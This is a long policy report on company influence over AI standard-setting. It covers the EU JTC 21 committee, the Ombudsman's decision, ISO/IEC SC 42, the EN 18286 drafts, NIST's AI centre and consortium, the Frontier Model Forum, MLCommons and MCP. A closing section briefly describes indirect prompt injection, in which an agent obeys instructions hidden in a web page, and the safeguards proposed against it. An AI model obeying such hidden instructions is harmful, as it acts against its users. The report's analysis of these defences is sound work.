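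Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, agreed that large companies usually have more resources than non-profit groups, even when those groups do everything they can. Someone from a non-profit said it had taken nine months just to get access to documents. In June 2025, the Commission's evaluation of the law on standardisation similarly found that EU funding mostly covers the four organisations' costs, but that long projects, the structure of the standards bodies and a shortage of skills still limit what the four can do.

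ANEC has tried to work around its lack of a vote by copying multinational companies and working through the national committees, where countries form their positions. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes an AI task force, paid for by a foundation fund, that trains consumer advocates to join these committees. It had nine members from eight countries. Eight countries are fewer than a quarter of the 34, and one advocate in a committee of fifty or ninety people will find it hard to change a national position alone.

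### The Ombudsman's decision

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025, relying on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and said that the Commission must monitor their preparation in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to such standards. The campaigners argued that the same openness should apply to the people and meetings that produce them. They wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests.

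The Commission answered that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the right of access does not yet apply. It added that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests, since these bodies sell their standards. The commercial argument has some force for drafts, which a company might use instead of buying the final text, but very little for affiliations, because disclosing who employs the experts would not reduce sales.

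The Commission also rejected the rules that apply to its own expert groups. Those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider and deprive the committee of their expertise. The objection to those rules is sound, but Corporate Europe Observatory's demands did not depend on excluding companies. IEEE requires disclosure and lets company staff participate fully, and the same approach would meet the Commission's concern.

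The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, did not think the first reply had settled the matter. She wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the Court had taken no position on access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked the Commission to meet her staff and explain whether it had legal means to require more transparency.

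She closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), gives three reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it reviews the substance of each standard before approving it, and it is working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use its available means to make the standards bodies more transparent, and suggested how. Her office announced the outcome two days later under a headline that emphasized this request, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

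The Ombudsman's decision covers only the Commission's conduct. It does not determine whether JTC 21 has a fair balance of interests, because the Ombudsman oversees EU institutions and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. The finding also relies on the Commission's review of finished standards, which can catch a clause that conflicts with the AI Act. The review is less useful where the Act allows several levels of strictness and the committee has picked the one its members found easiest to meet, because the reviewers cannot see who argued for it.

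The Commission has other sources of information. Its seven observers attend meetings and explain the law to the experts but do not draft. CEN and CENELEC must also report every six months on how they have enabled small firms and societal groups to take part. The duties under Regulation 1025/2012, the main EU law on standardisation, that the Commission listed for the Ombudsman concern work programmes, drafts and participation in general. None requires a standards body to record an expert's employer. The Commission began preparing a revision of the regulation in June 2025, when it published its evaluation.

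### SC 42: posts without a headcount

Much of what JTC 21 publishes comes from SC 42. Eight of the 11 documents it had published by May 2025 were adoptions of ISO/IEC texts, and four more international standards had already passed their European vote. The two committees are also developing a standard on recording events in AI systems, under ISO/IEC's lead, which is meant to support the Act's record-keeping rules. The make-up of SC 42 could therefore affect European law directly.

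There seems to be no count for SC 42 like the two for JTC 21. The best evidence Corporate Europe Observatory offered was a 2004 study of ISO standards in general, which found that industry and consultants together made up half of the participants, academics and researchers less than a tenth, and non-governmental organisations 3%. The study is more than twenty years old and does not cover AI specifically. People who had worked in both committees told the group that JTC 21 was more diverse and that large technology companies did the international work almost alone. They may be right, but these are impressions, and people who agree to talk to a campaign group are more likely to be unhappy with companies' influence.

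More is known about who holds the posts. In January 2025 the chair of SC 42 was a vice president of Futurewei, Huawei's research and development arm. The convenors of its working groups included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA, and a consultant who had worked for Microsoft for 17 years. JTC 21's progress chart named the editors of seven related ISO/IEC standards. Six of the editors represented companies, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM.

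An editor has more chance than most members to influence the wording, and a convenor decides when a working group agrees. Six out of seven is a striking share, but the sample is small, and the chart covered only standards relevant to JTC 21. The share may also partly reflect experience, as with the chairs at 3GPP and the IETF.

The chair's affiliation also shows how little a national label explains. SC 42's secretariat is in the United States, but its chair worked for a subsidiary of a Chinese company that the US government has long treated as a security risk. The ISO/IEC rule requiring chairs to set aside national positions does not cover their employers' interests.

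People without a corporate employer face higher barriers at SC 42 than at JTC 21. The EU-funded organisations have no automatic right to take part in ISO/IEC's work, and Dornier said that following both committees would take twice the resources. Civil society members of JTC 21 sometimes heard that colleagues were about to discuss a subject in SC 42 meetings that they could not attend themselves. The workload is another barrier. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed 44 published SC 42 standards and 48 in development in July 2026. A company with several standards specialists can divide the 48 projects among them, while an academic working alone can follow one or two.

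Some SC 42 members think joining is too hard. In April 2025 they discussed a Canadian paper on making it easier to take part, and the committee then surveyed its national bodies on how they recruit and keep members. ETUC reported that proposals would follow. Easier entry could bring in more academics and small firms, but large companies could also use it, and they have more people to send. A survey of recruitment methods would not by itself show whom the recruits work for.

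## The AI drafts: quality, delay and company influence

Membership lists can show that companies had the opportunity to shape the AI standards, but judging whether they did requires the texts and their history. Although JTC 21 keeps its working documents confidential, the Commission has described its review of all the drafts for the AI Act, countries have voted on several texts, and one has become a harmonised standard.

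### The review of February 2025

In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed every draft that JTC 21 was preparing for the Act. They came from the AI Office, which supervises the Act, from a team that coordinates digital standards, and from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service. The Commission can hire outside consultants for such checks, but this time it used its own staff and kept the consultants' checklist, which it had agreed with CEN-CENELEC.

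Under the checklist, a draft should have clear wording and reproducible tests, and it should fit EU law without interpreting the law or repeating it unsuitably. Its requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. That rule suits toys and lifts but fits the AI Act less well, because the Act also obliges providers to run a quality management system, and a standard on that subject has to set requirements for the organisation itself.

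In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission said the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. It gave no examples and did not say whether the requirements had too little detail or too much. Too little seems more likely, because wording that leaves room for arbitrary choices fails the checklist. A clause requiring "adequate accuracy" would fail unless it also named the measure, the test data and the largest acceptable error.

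If companies had protected their own freedom, one would expect vague requirements, and several of Gornet's interviewees accused them of doing so. The other two problems, overlapping standards and inconsistent terms, are less clearly due to company influence, since a provider gains little from them. They could easily arise when several working groups write related texts at the same time. JTC 21 has a task group that looks for gaps, overlaps and inconsistent terms across the drafts.

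### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not qualify

A quality management system is the set of procedures, responsibilities and records that a company uses to maintain the quality of its products. In 2023, SC 42 had published ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation. JTC 21 could have saved a lot of work by adopting it for the Act, but the Commission assessed the standard and ruled it out because it defines "risk" differently from the Act and its management system has a different purpose.

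Like other ISO standards for management systems, ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation weighs against its own objectives. In the AI Act, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and the Act aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a company might sell software that ranks job applicants and wrongly marks down anyone with a career gap. Under the ISO definition, the company could record the risk as complaints and lost customers, and rate it low because few applicants would ever find out. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts even if nobody notices it. ISO/IEC 42001 does ask organisations to assess how their systems affect people, but it lets them decide how much risk to accept.

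Company influence could explain the difference. Company employees hold many of the leading posts in SC 42, and a company already certified under ISO/IEC 42001 would have saved money if the Commission had accepted the standard. But ISO uses much the same definition of risk in its standards on other subjects, such as information security, so SC 42 probably inherited it. The committee was also writing for organisations in every country, before EU legislators had finished the Act.

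The ruling meant that JTC 21 had to write its own text. ETUC reported in September 2024 that the committee had approved a project on quality management for the Act, and had declined to develop its risk management and trustworthiness standards jointly with ISO/IEC because of the specific European context. CEN and CENELEC later put ISO/IEC 42001 to a vote as an ordinary European standard with no legal role under the Act. Buyers may confuse it with the quality management standard written for the Act, and take a certificate for one as proof of compliance with the other.

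### Late by whose clock?

The Commission's first request, in 2023, gave CEN and CENELEC until 30 April 2025 to deliver the standards. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, so the experts began work before they knew its final wording. Later that year, the JRC published its brief on the characteristics expected of the standards. When ETUC reported that the quality management project had approval, the deadline was about seven months away.

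In April 2025, ETUC warned of delays but still expected the drafts to enter public enquiry one after another over the summer. The first did so in the autumn. According to ETUC, Commission representatives at JTC 21's Copenhagen plenary that November blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. About 200 people had registered for the meeting, so the shortage must have been of people able and willing to write. This fits the estimate by one of Gornet's interviewees that about fifteen people did the active work.

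The committee was not slow compared with the usual pace of European standards. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) puts the average at six years. The quality management standard took about two years from project approval to publication, and less than four from the Commission's first request to legal effect. The drafts missed their deadline, but few committees could have met it, whoever employed their members.

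### Fast-track drafting

On 30 September 2025, the Technical Board of CEN and CENELEC, which oversees all their standards projects, stopped registering new JTC 21 projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the committee had taken the requested standards through public enquiry. According to ETUC's summary, the board adopted exceptional measures in mid-October. If countries approved a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual formal vote. JTC 21 was also to set up small groups of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts and then show them to the working groups for final comments.

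Some experts objected, and the committee's chair wrote an implementation plan to take account of their concerns. ETUC did not say what the concerns were, but both measures could increase a company's influence. Experts who are already active tend to have employers who give them the time, although the few civil society experts are also very active. In a drafting group of six, a single company's engineer would have much more influence than in a full working group. Skipping the formal vote removes one of the two chances countries have to reject a text.

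CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) defended the measures as exceptional and temporary, and stressed that the enquiry remained open to all national members and stakeholders. Anyone in a member country can comment on a draft during the enquiry without joining the national body. But if a draft passed, the committee would deal with the comments only in the next version, and companies could meanwhile be relying on a text with known faults. The Commission reduced this danger by promising to assess each requested standard before its enquiry. It did so with the cybersecurity draft, which the experts then had to rewrite extensively.

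### The first draft fails its vote

The quality management draft, prEN 18286, was the first to go to enquiry (the prefix "pr" marks a draft). The working group agreed on the text unanimously on 14 October 2025, but countries rejected it in the enquiry, which closed in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. ETUC reported that the draft fell short both on the number of national members in favour and on the share of the population they represented.

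Because the draft had failed, CEN and CENELEC could not skip the formal vote. The project editor proposed an answer to every comment, and the experts scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to settle the disputed ones. Office Open XML had also received five days for about a thousand issues, but this time countries voted again on the revised text. CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that this vote closed on 11 June. The standard passed after an extra round of less than five months and came out in July.

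Oddly, experts agreed unanimously on a text that their countries then rejected. Companies may have preferred to fight it in the national committees, where their role is harder to see. Other members of those committees may have found the draft too weak or badly written. The fast track may also have played a part, because a country that voted yes would have had its comments put off until the next version. Any country that cared about its comments therefore had a reason to vote no.

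Simcoe compared IETF standards with IETF documents that nobody has to follow, and JTC 21's other work allows a rough version of that comparison. The committee's standard on the competences of professional AI ethicists, which the Commission had not requested, passed its enquiry with comments a few weeks before the draft with legal consequences failed its own. Commercial interests could explain the difference, but so could more careful reading of a text that matters more, and a single pair of drafts is weak evidence.

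### One word in the scope

Public documents show one small change to the quality management standard between draft and publication. In December 2025, ETUC gave the draft's scope as the "definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement" of a quality management system. The published scope, given in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), covers definition, implementation and maintenance but not improvement.

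This seems to weaken the duty, since a provider may no longer have to keep improving its system. But the change may simply have brought the text closer to the law, as the Commission's checklist requires. Continual improvement is a standard part of ISO's management standards, while the Act requires only a system that ensures compliance. The draft had certainly borrowed from the management tradition, as the contents list in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* shows about six pages of definitions relating to management systems and about one relating to the AI Act.

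A scope statement also describes what a standard covers without setting requirements, so clauses on improvement may have survived later in the document. The record of comments could show who asked for the deletion and why, but CEN and CENELEC do not publish it. Even the full record might name only a country, because comments arrive through national bodies.

At least one organisation outside industry supports the published text. The consumer organisation ANEC says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* that the standard gives consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. ANEC's experts helped to write the text from the beginning, so they had some reason to praise it, but they would also have been among the first to complain if companies had severely weakened it.

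### Postponing the law

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties for high-risk systems should apply once support tools, including harmonised standards, were available, and by fixed dates at the latest. In Farrell and Simcoe's war-of-attrition model, delay hurts both sides. Under the proposal, a provider on the committee that disliked the duties could have gained from further argument among the experts until those dates.

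The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which Parliament and the Council adopted in July 2026, drops the link to the standards and keeps only fixed dates. Its preamble attributes a heavier burden on companies than expected to delays in the standards and in the creation of national authorities and assessment procedures. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that most stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, sixteen months longer than before. The remaining high-risk duties, for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, start in August 2028.

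Providers of high-risk systems have already benefited from delay once, but now that the dates are fixed, further stalling gains a company nothing unless legislators give way again. There is no public evidence that any company stalled in order to benefit. Many had good reason to want the standards quickly, because without them each provider has to work out alone how to show that it complies.

The Commission could also write its own rules, known as common specifications, if the standards fail. It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if the finished texts proved unsatisfactory. In October 2026 it proposed clearer rules on when it may use common specifications and firmer deadlines for the standards it requests. The proposal would also let other standards organisations contribute, which might bring in more expertise but could also give companies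 the choice of forum that Lerner and Tirole analysed.

Of the requested standards, Portail Qualité listed only the one on quality management as published in July 2026. These are the latest stages on record:

| Subject | Standard | Latest stage on record |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published July 2026; cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Sent to public enquiry in May 2026 |
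| Logging, transparency, human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Draft; one part had become three by July 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Formerly part 2 of prEN 18229 | Enquiry planned for February 2026; not among the major projects listed in July |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft, rewritten after the Commission's review |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft; due to reach the Commission by June 2026 |
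| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Draft; due to reach the Commission by June 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Draft; enquiry planned for February 2026 |
| Recording of events (joint with SC 42) | ISO/IEC 24970 | Draft; enquiry closed in February 2026 |

Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records the citation of EN 18286. Since 14 October 2026, providers that follow the standard have been presumed to conform to the requirements it covers.

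### Did companies soften the duties?

Critics inside and outside JTC 21 think that large companies dominate the work, and some blame the companies for vague requirements. The Commission points to industry's expertise and argues that companies are the main users of harmonised standards. The second argument is weak because the standards exist largely to protect people who do not use them.

The argument from expertise is stronger. If a lack of qualified people caused most of the delay, removing company experts would make the drafts even later. But the February 2025 review found faults in scope, structure and fit. Fixing these takes drafting skill and legal knowledge at least as much as knowledge of how AI systems work. Public money could pay for both kinds of expertise. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the StandICT grant programme has paid over 7 million euros to more than 900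 people, or roughly 7,800 euros each, for work on all kinds of digital standards. For someone who spends 300 hours a year on one working group, as Gornet's small-firm owner did, one average grant would pay about 26 euros an hour for one year.

Time pressure can weaken a standard even without company influence. JTC 21 received contributions for a catalogue of AI risks, but ETUC reported that the committee set them aside to finish the risk management standard sooner. The catalogue would help auditors notice risks that a provider had overlooked. Work on it was to resume in 2026, after the main draft. Lack of time explains why the committee left something out, but companies may have influenced what it left out.

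The evidence that the drafts were deliberately softened comes mainly from participants' accounts. The drafts' faults are compatible with deliberate softening, but a new field, vocabulary borrowed from ISO, too few writers and a deadline set before the law was final would probably have produced most of them anyway. A better test would be whether company staff objected more often to the clauses that are most expensive for providers, such as numerical limits on errors, than to inexpensive ones. Only CEN and CENELEC have the records needed to check this.

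### A code without a committee

At about the same time, the EU used a different process to produce a voluntary code of practice under the Act for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. A small group of independent experts chaired the drafting and wrote the text, while model developers, civil society groups and others commented on successive drafts. The first draft appeared in November 2024. Although the process involved no national votes, the final text came out in July 2025, about ten weeks after its deadline.

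The independent chairs also made changes that pleased companies. Early drafts required every signatory with the most powerful models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of further risks to consider, and some members of the European Parliament protested. Developers had complained that the drafts went further than the Act. But the chairs also had a legal reason for the change, because the Act defines systemic risks as those specific to the most capable models, and much simpler systems can discriminate. Public claims of credit would not settle whether the complaints or the legal argument led to the change, because a company that had won a concession would gain little from advertising it.

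Independence did not make the code precise either. One of its commitments divides responsibility for managing systemic risk within a company into four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. More than a year after the code appeared, the European Commission published a report on how to interpret that commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The report found that the measure defining the four roles most needed clarification, and it added a detailed checklist. If JTC 21 had written the same clause, critics might well have attributed its vagueness to company influence.

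The two texts also carry different legal weight, which makes the comparison looser. Signing the code is voluntary and does not bring the presumption of conformity, so companies have less reason to fight over each word than they do in JTC 21. But influence is easier to study in the code, because its successive drafts and the names of its chairs were public. A reader can see what changed and knows whom to ask about it.

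## NIST and the forums run by AI companies

NIST, the US standards agency, writes most of its AI guidance much as the chairs of the EU's code of practice wrote theirs. Staff draft a text, the public comments, and the staff decide what to change. AI companies also pay for forums that publish reports, tests and protocols, including the Frontier Model Forum, MLCommons and the Agentic AI Foundation. None of these bodies holds a national ballot before publishing a text, so researchers cannot look for company influence in voting records.

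### Comments in place of votes

NIST asked for comments on several AI drafts in 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* covers automated tests of language models, and *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) covers evaluation in general. NIST opened a third draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until February 2027. "Uplift" is how much an AI system improves what a person can do, for example by helping a novice make a dangerous chemical.

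The best-documented consultation concerned AI agents, systems that act for their users by sending e-mails, running code or buying things. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) told commenters that NIST would publish their submissions unchanged. Anyone can therefore read what Google or Microsoft asked for, which is impossible in JTC 21.

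Respondents submitted more than 80 substantive comments. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) lists submissions from 71 organisations and projects. About 40 are companies and about a dozen are trade associations or industry coalitions, so industry accounts for roughly three-quarters of the list. Five submissions came from university researchers and one from a regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency. The list includes no consumer organisation or trade union.

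Companies comment to NIST under their own names, so readers don't have to guess whether an engineer is giving a personal opinion. But a company's views can still reach NIST more than once. Microsoft sent a comment, and so did the Frontier Model Forum, the Information Technology Industry Council, the software association BSA and the Partnership on AI, all of which have Microsoft as a member. This resembles the seven objections from one company's staff in JTC 21, except that readers can look up each association's members. NIST's staff, like an IETF chair, can also consider a point on its merits, regardless of how many people make it.

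The most common request was that NIST extend its existing security guidance to AI agents instead of writing a separate framework. Amazon and Microsoft asked for this, but so did the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. NIST staff's own summary, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), reported wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that established security principles still apply but need adapting.

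### Whose comments change the text?

In 2024 NIST published a draft, NIST AI 800-1, on preventing people from misusing powerful AI models. The trade association SIIA asked the agency to label practices "aspirational" where it could not yet give technical guidance on them. NIST then issued a second draft with two new appendices and changes based on the comments it had received. NIST did not say in its announcement whose comments led to the changes.

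No published study seems to trace changes in NIST's AI documents to particular commenters. For binding federal rules, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) compared almost 1,700 comments with the changes agencies made to about 30 rules. It found that the final rules moved towards what businesses had asked for but not towards what other commenters wanted. NIST guidance is voluntary, so companies may fight less hard over it. NIST staff may also find companies' comments more useful because they contain more technical detail.

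A researcher could repeat the exercise with NIST AI 800-1, since both drafts are public. Matching a request to a change would not prove that the request caused the change, because several commenters may have asked for the same thing or the staff may have already planned it. Requests that only one kind of commenter made would be the most informative. NIST has shown some interest in evaluating standards development and published a contractor's report on it, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026).

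### An agency with its own instructions

The NIST staff who write about advanced AI also work for an employer whose instructions have changed. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST, had the task of developing tests and guidelines to "help accelerate safe AI innovation", in the words of NIST's announcement of agreements with AI developers (NIST, 2024). In 2025 the Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

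The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the rush to carry out the order at NASA.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing, and it helps industry write voluntary standards. It evaluates risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and work to ensure US dominance of international standards.

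An official who follows these instructions serves the government's interest, so she is no more neutral than a company's engineer. The government has good reason to want a strict answer on questions such as how to test for chemical weapons risk, but it may have no such reason when a requirement mainly suits the EU's AI Act. This could affect Europe because JTC 21 adopts many of SC 42's standards.

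The centre also seems to have lost some independence from the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites two former officials who said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent head, and Congress had asked in August why it had stopped publishing reports on the safety of certain AI systems. Critics feared that officials would soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others hoped that closeness to the president would bring more money.

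The centre still publishes guidance. In October 2026 the NSA announced advice on handling incidents with AI systems that it had issued with the centre and other agencies (NSA, 2026). Earlier that year the centre evaluated two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Only the reports on particular systems, which could embarrass a company most, seem to have stopped.

Access to American companies' unreleased models depends on the companies' consent. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to test models before release. The agreements are voluntary, so CAISI could lose access if it upset the companies. Its budget is 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, which leaves it little room to work without their help. However, ABC News reports that OpenAI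 had urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which would be odd if the company expected only trouble from an independent evaluator or already controlled it.

### The consortium

Outside organisations can work more closely with NIST by joining its AI consortium than by submitting comments. NIST announced the consortium in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 280 members, and it began work in early 2024. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, added AI adoption and the promotion of American AI technology to its aims, and asked for new members.

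Any organisation with relevant technical capabilities can apply, and NIST accepts complete applications first come, first served. According to MeriTalk, NIST will review applications about twice a year. Each member signs a cooperative research agreement, a contract that lets a federal laboratory and an outside partner work together and share resources. Six task groups cover subjects such as evaluation methods, documentation, and chemical and biological security.

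The member list that NIST updated in October 2026 has 190 names. Sorted by type, they come out roughly as follows, though a few could go in more than one row:

| Type of member | Number |
|---|---|
| Companies, including consultancies and law firms | 99 |
| Universities and their institutes | 44 |
| Non-profit research and advocacy organisations | 27 |
| Trade associations and other industry or professional bodies | 16 |
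| Public bodies and others | 4 |

Companies make up just over half of the consortium's members, close to the share that Corporate Europe Observatory found in JTC 21. Some corporate groups are counted twice, since Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub are both members, as are Danaher and its subsidiary Beckman Coulter. IEEE's rules for company voting would not let a subsidiary hold a separate seat, but the consortium's members do not vote on NIST's guidance, so a second seat brings information and contacts more than power.

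The membership has shrunk by about a third from the original 280. Existing members had to sign an amendment to stay, and some may have disliked the new aims while others never replied. NIST chooses the members, so it could have used the relaunch to recruit more groups that represent the people AI systems affect. Admission in order of application favours organisations that watch for membership notices, as companies with a government affairs office routinely do.

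Some of the centre's partners write tests themselves. In October 2026 the data company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) meant to help government agencies judge the chemical risks of AI models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) calls it the first that Scale had published through its partnership with the centre. Scale sells services to AI developers, and Meta, which develops models that such a benchmark could test, bought 49% of it in 2025. Even IEEE's definition of control would treat the two companies as separate, because a 49% stake falls just short of it. This isn't evidence that DualChem is biased, but an agency that relies on it should know about Meta's stake in Scale.

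### Zero drafts

NIST staff can also influence a standard before any committee meets. In a pilot project that began in March 2025, NIST asks the public to suggest topics, chooses one, publishes a concept paper, and then writes and revises a "zero draft" of a standard in response to comments, which become part of the public record. It then submits the draft to a standards body as a proposal for a new project.

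Writing a zero draft gives NIST the advantage of drafting first, and it shares that advantage by consulting people who could never attend a committee for three years. But the committee can rewrite the text, and a company that has lost an argument with NIST can raise it again in committee.

One of the two zero drafts covers testing and evaluating AI systems, and the consortium has a task group for it. The group's members may therefore have more influence than someone who sends an e-mail. NIST describes the planned standard as a general framework built on "organization-defined requirements and objectives", without a focus on specific test methods. A developer could therefore follow the standard while choosing its own pass mark. Agency staff chose this approach, perhaps because one set of tests could not suit both a medical scanner and a chatbot, but critics would have suspected industry capture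 if a committee of company engineers had written the same scope.

NIST released the pilot's first full draft, on public documentation of AI models and datasets, in July 2026, sixteen months after the project began. The standards body that takes up the draft will then follow its own procedure, which can last three years at ISO and IEC.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It admits only companies that develop the most capable AI models, so universities and consumer groups cannot join. Its members pay for and govern it. It has published briefs and technical reports on testing models for dangerous capabilities and on companies' safety frameworks for managing severe risks. It also runs a fund that pays outside researchers.

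The Frontier Model Forum's members can disagree privately and publish only what they agree on. *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), the Forum's comment to NIST on agents, uses "we" throughout the passages that welcome the agency's work. A reader cannot tell which company wanted which sentence, or whether one of them insisted on leaving something out. The companies in DensiFi, the private alliance behind 802.11ax, likewise settled their differences before other engineers saw a proposal. They could then outvote outsiders, though, while the Forum's members have no such power over NIST.

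In 2025 the Forum's members agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities and threats in their models. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, defines information sharing as an exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. The Forum's agreement covers only its member companies. It is sensible to keep the details of an unfixed weakness to a few people, but doing so also prevents outsiders from checking whether the companies act on what they learn.

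### MLCommons

MLCommons, a consortium open to companies and universities, grew out of a benchmark for the speed of machine-learning hardware. Its AI risk working group includes academics and civil society groups as well as company engineers, so it is much more open than the Forum. In December 2024, MLCommons released AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots.

MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark tests a chatbot with thousands of prompts in twelve hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction, and software judges whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules. MLCommons published 12,000 practice prompts and kept another 12,000 hidden for the official test, so that developers could not train their models on the test prompts.

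Most of the grades depend on how a chatbot compares with a reference system that MLCommons built from freely available models. A chatbot is "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many bad answers as the reference, and "Very Good" if it gives fewer than half as many. If the reference gave bad answers to 2% of the prompts, a "Good" chatbot could do so on up to 3%, or 360 of 12,000. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit of 0.1%, or fewer than 12 bad answers.

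AILuminate does well on two parts of technical quality, because its thresholds are precise and anyone with access to the test can reproduce them. It is harder to say whether the grades are sufficient for the benchmark's purpose. A relative grade lets buyers compare products, but it defines good performance relative to what the industry currently achieves. Members who sell chatbots would benefit from that choice, but engineers with no stake might make it too, because nobody knows what rate of bad answers a society should accept.

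### Protocols for AI agents

Agents need a common way to connect to other software, and a standard for this is closer to the kind that companies have long written well. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI systems to outside tools and data, in November 2024. In December 2025 it gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. At the same time, Block contributed agent software and OpenAI contributed a file format for agents.

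Companies pay to join the foundation, whose governing board controls the budget and approves new projects. The board leaves technical decisions to each project. At the time of the transfer, MCP's governance rules reserved no seats for companies and tied each maintainer's position to the person rather than the employer. Individual voting at IEEE follows the same principle, and the doubts about it apply here too. Anyone can propose a change to MCP in public, as at the IETF.

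This approach produced three versions of the protocol in seven months, less time than ISO and IEC allow for some drafts to pass from one ballot to the next. But people were already building products on the first version when a revision in March 2025 added a standard way for a server to check whether an agent had permission to use it. Identity specialists, including staff of the security company Okta, argued that the revision gave tool providers a job better left to dedicated login services. A second revision in June separated the two roles.

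NIST has officially encouraged such projects. Its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out three aims in February 2026: industry-led standards, community-maintained open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

| Body | Who may join | Who decides on the text | Main AI output | Part that outsiders play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
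| NIST | Anyone may comment; organisations may apply to the consortium | Agency staff | Guidance, evaluations, zero drafts | Public comments |
| Frontier Model Forum | Developers of the most capable models | Member companies | Briefs and technical reports | Grants for outside researchers |
| MLCommons | Companies and universities | Working groups | AILuminate | Academics and civil society in the working group |
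| Agentic AI Foundation | Paying members; anyone may contribute to projects | Each project's maintainers | MCP and other tools for agents | Public proposals |

### The same questions, with and without companies

Comparing these bodies' work with independent work on the same subject tests for capture more directly than counting members does. The comments on agent security allow one such comparison. In an attack known as indirect prompt injection, an agent reads a web page and obeys instructions hidden in it. Wallsten and Lam report that the Frontier Model Forum wanted at least one fixed safeguard outside the model. This could be ordinary software that blocks any payment above a set amount, whatever the model decides. CSET and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also rejected relying on the model to refuse, citing attacks that had beaten defences inside models more than 90%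 of the time.

On this question, company and independent experts agree. The Forum's position is also somewhat credible because the Forum concedes that its members' models are not safe enough by themselves. It argued that more guidance is needed because the field is new and agents are hard to evaluate, whereas Gornet's interviewees had accused companies of using a field's immaturity as an excuse to avoid requirements.

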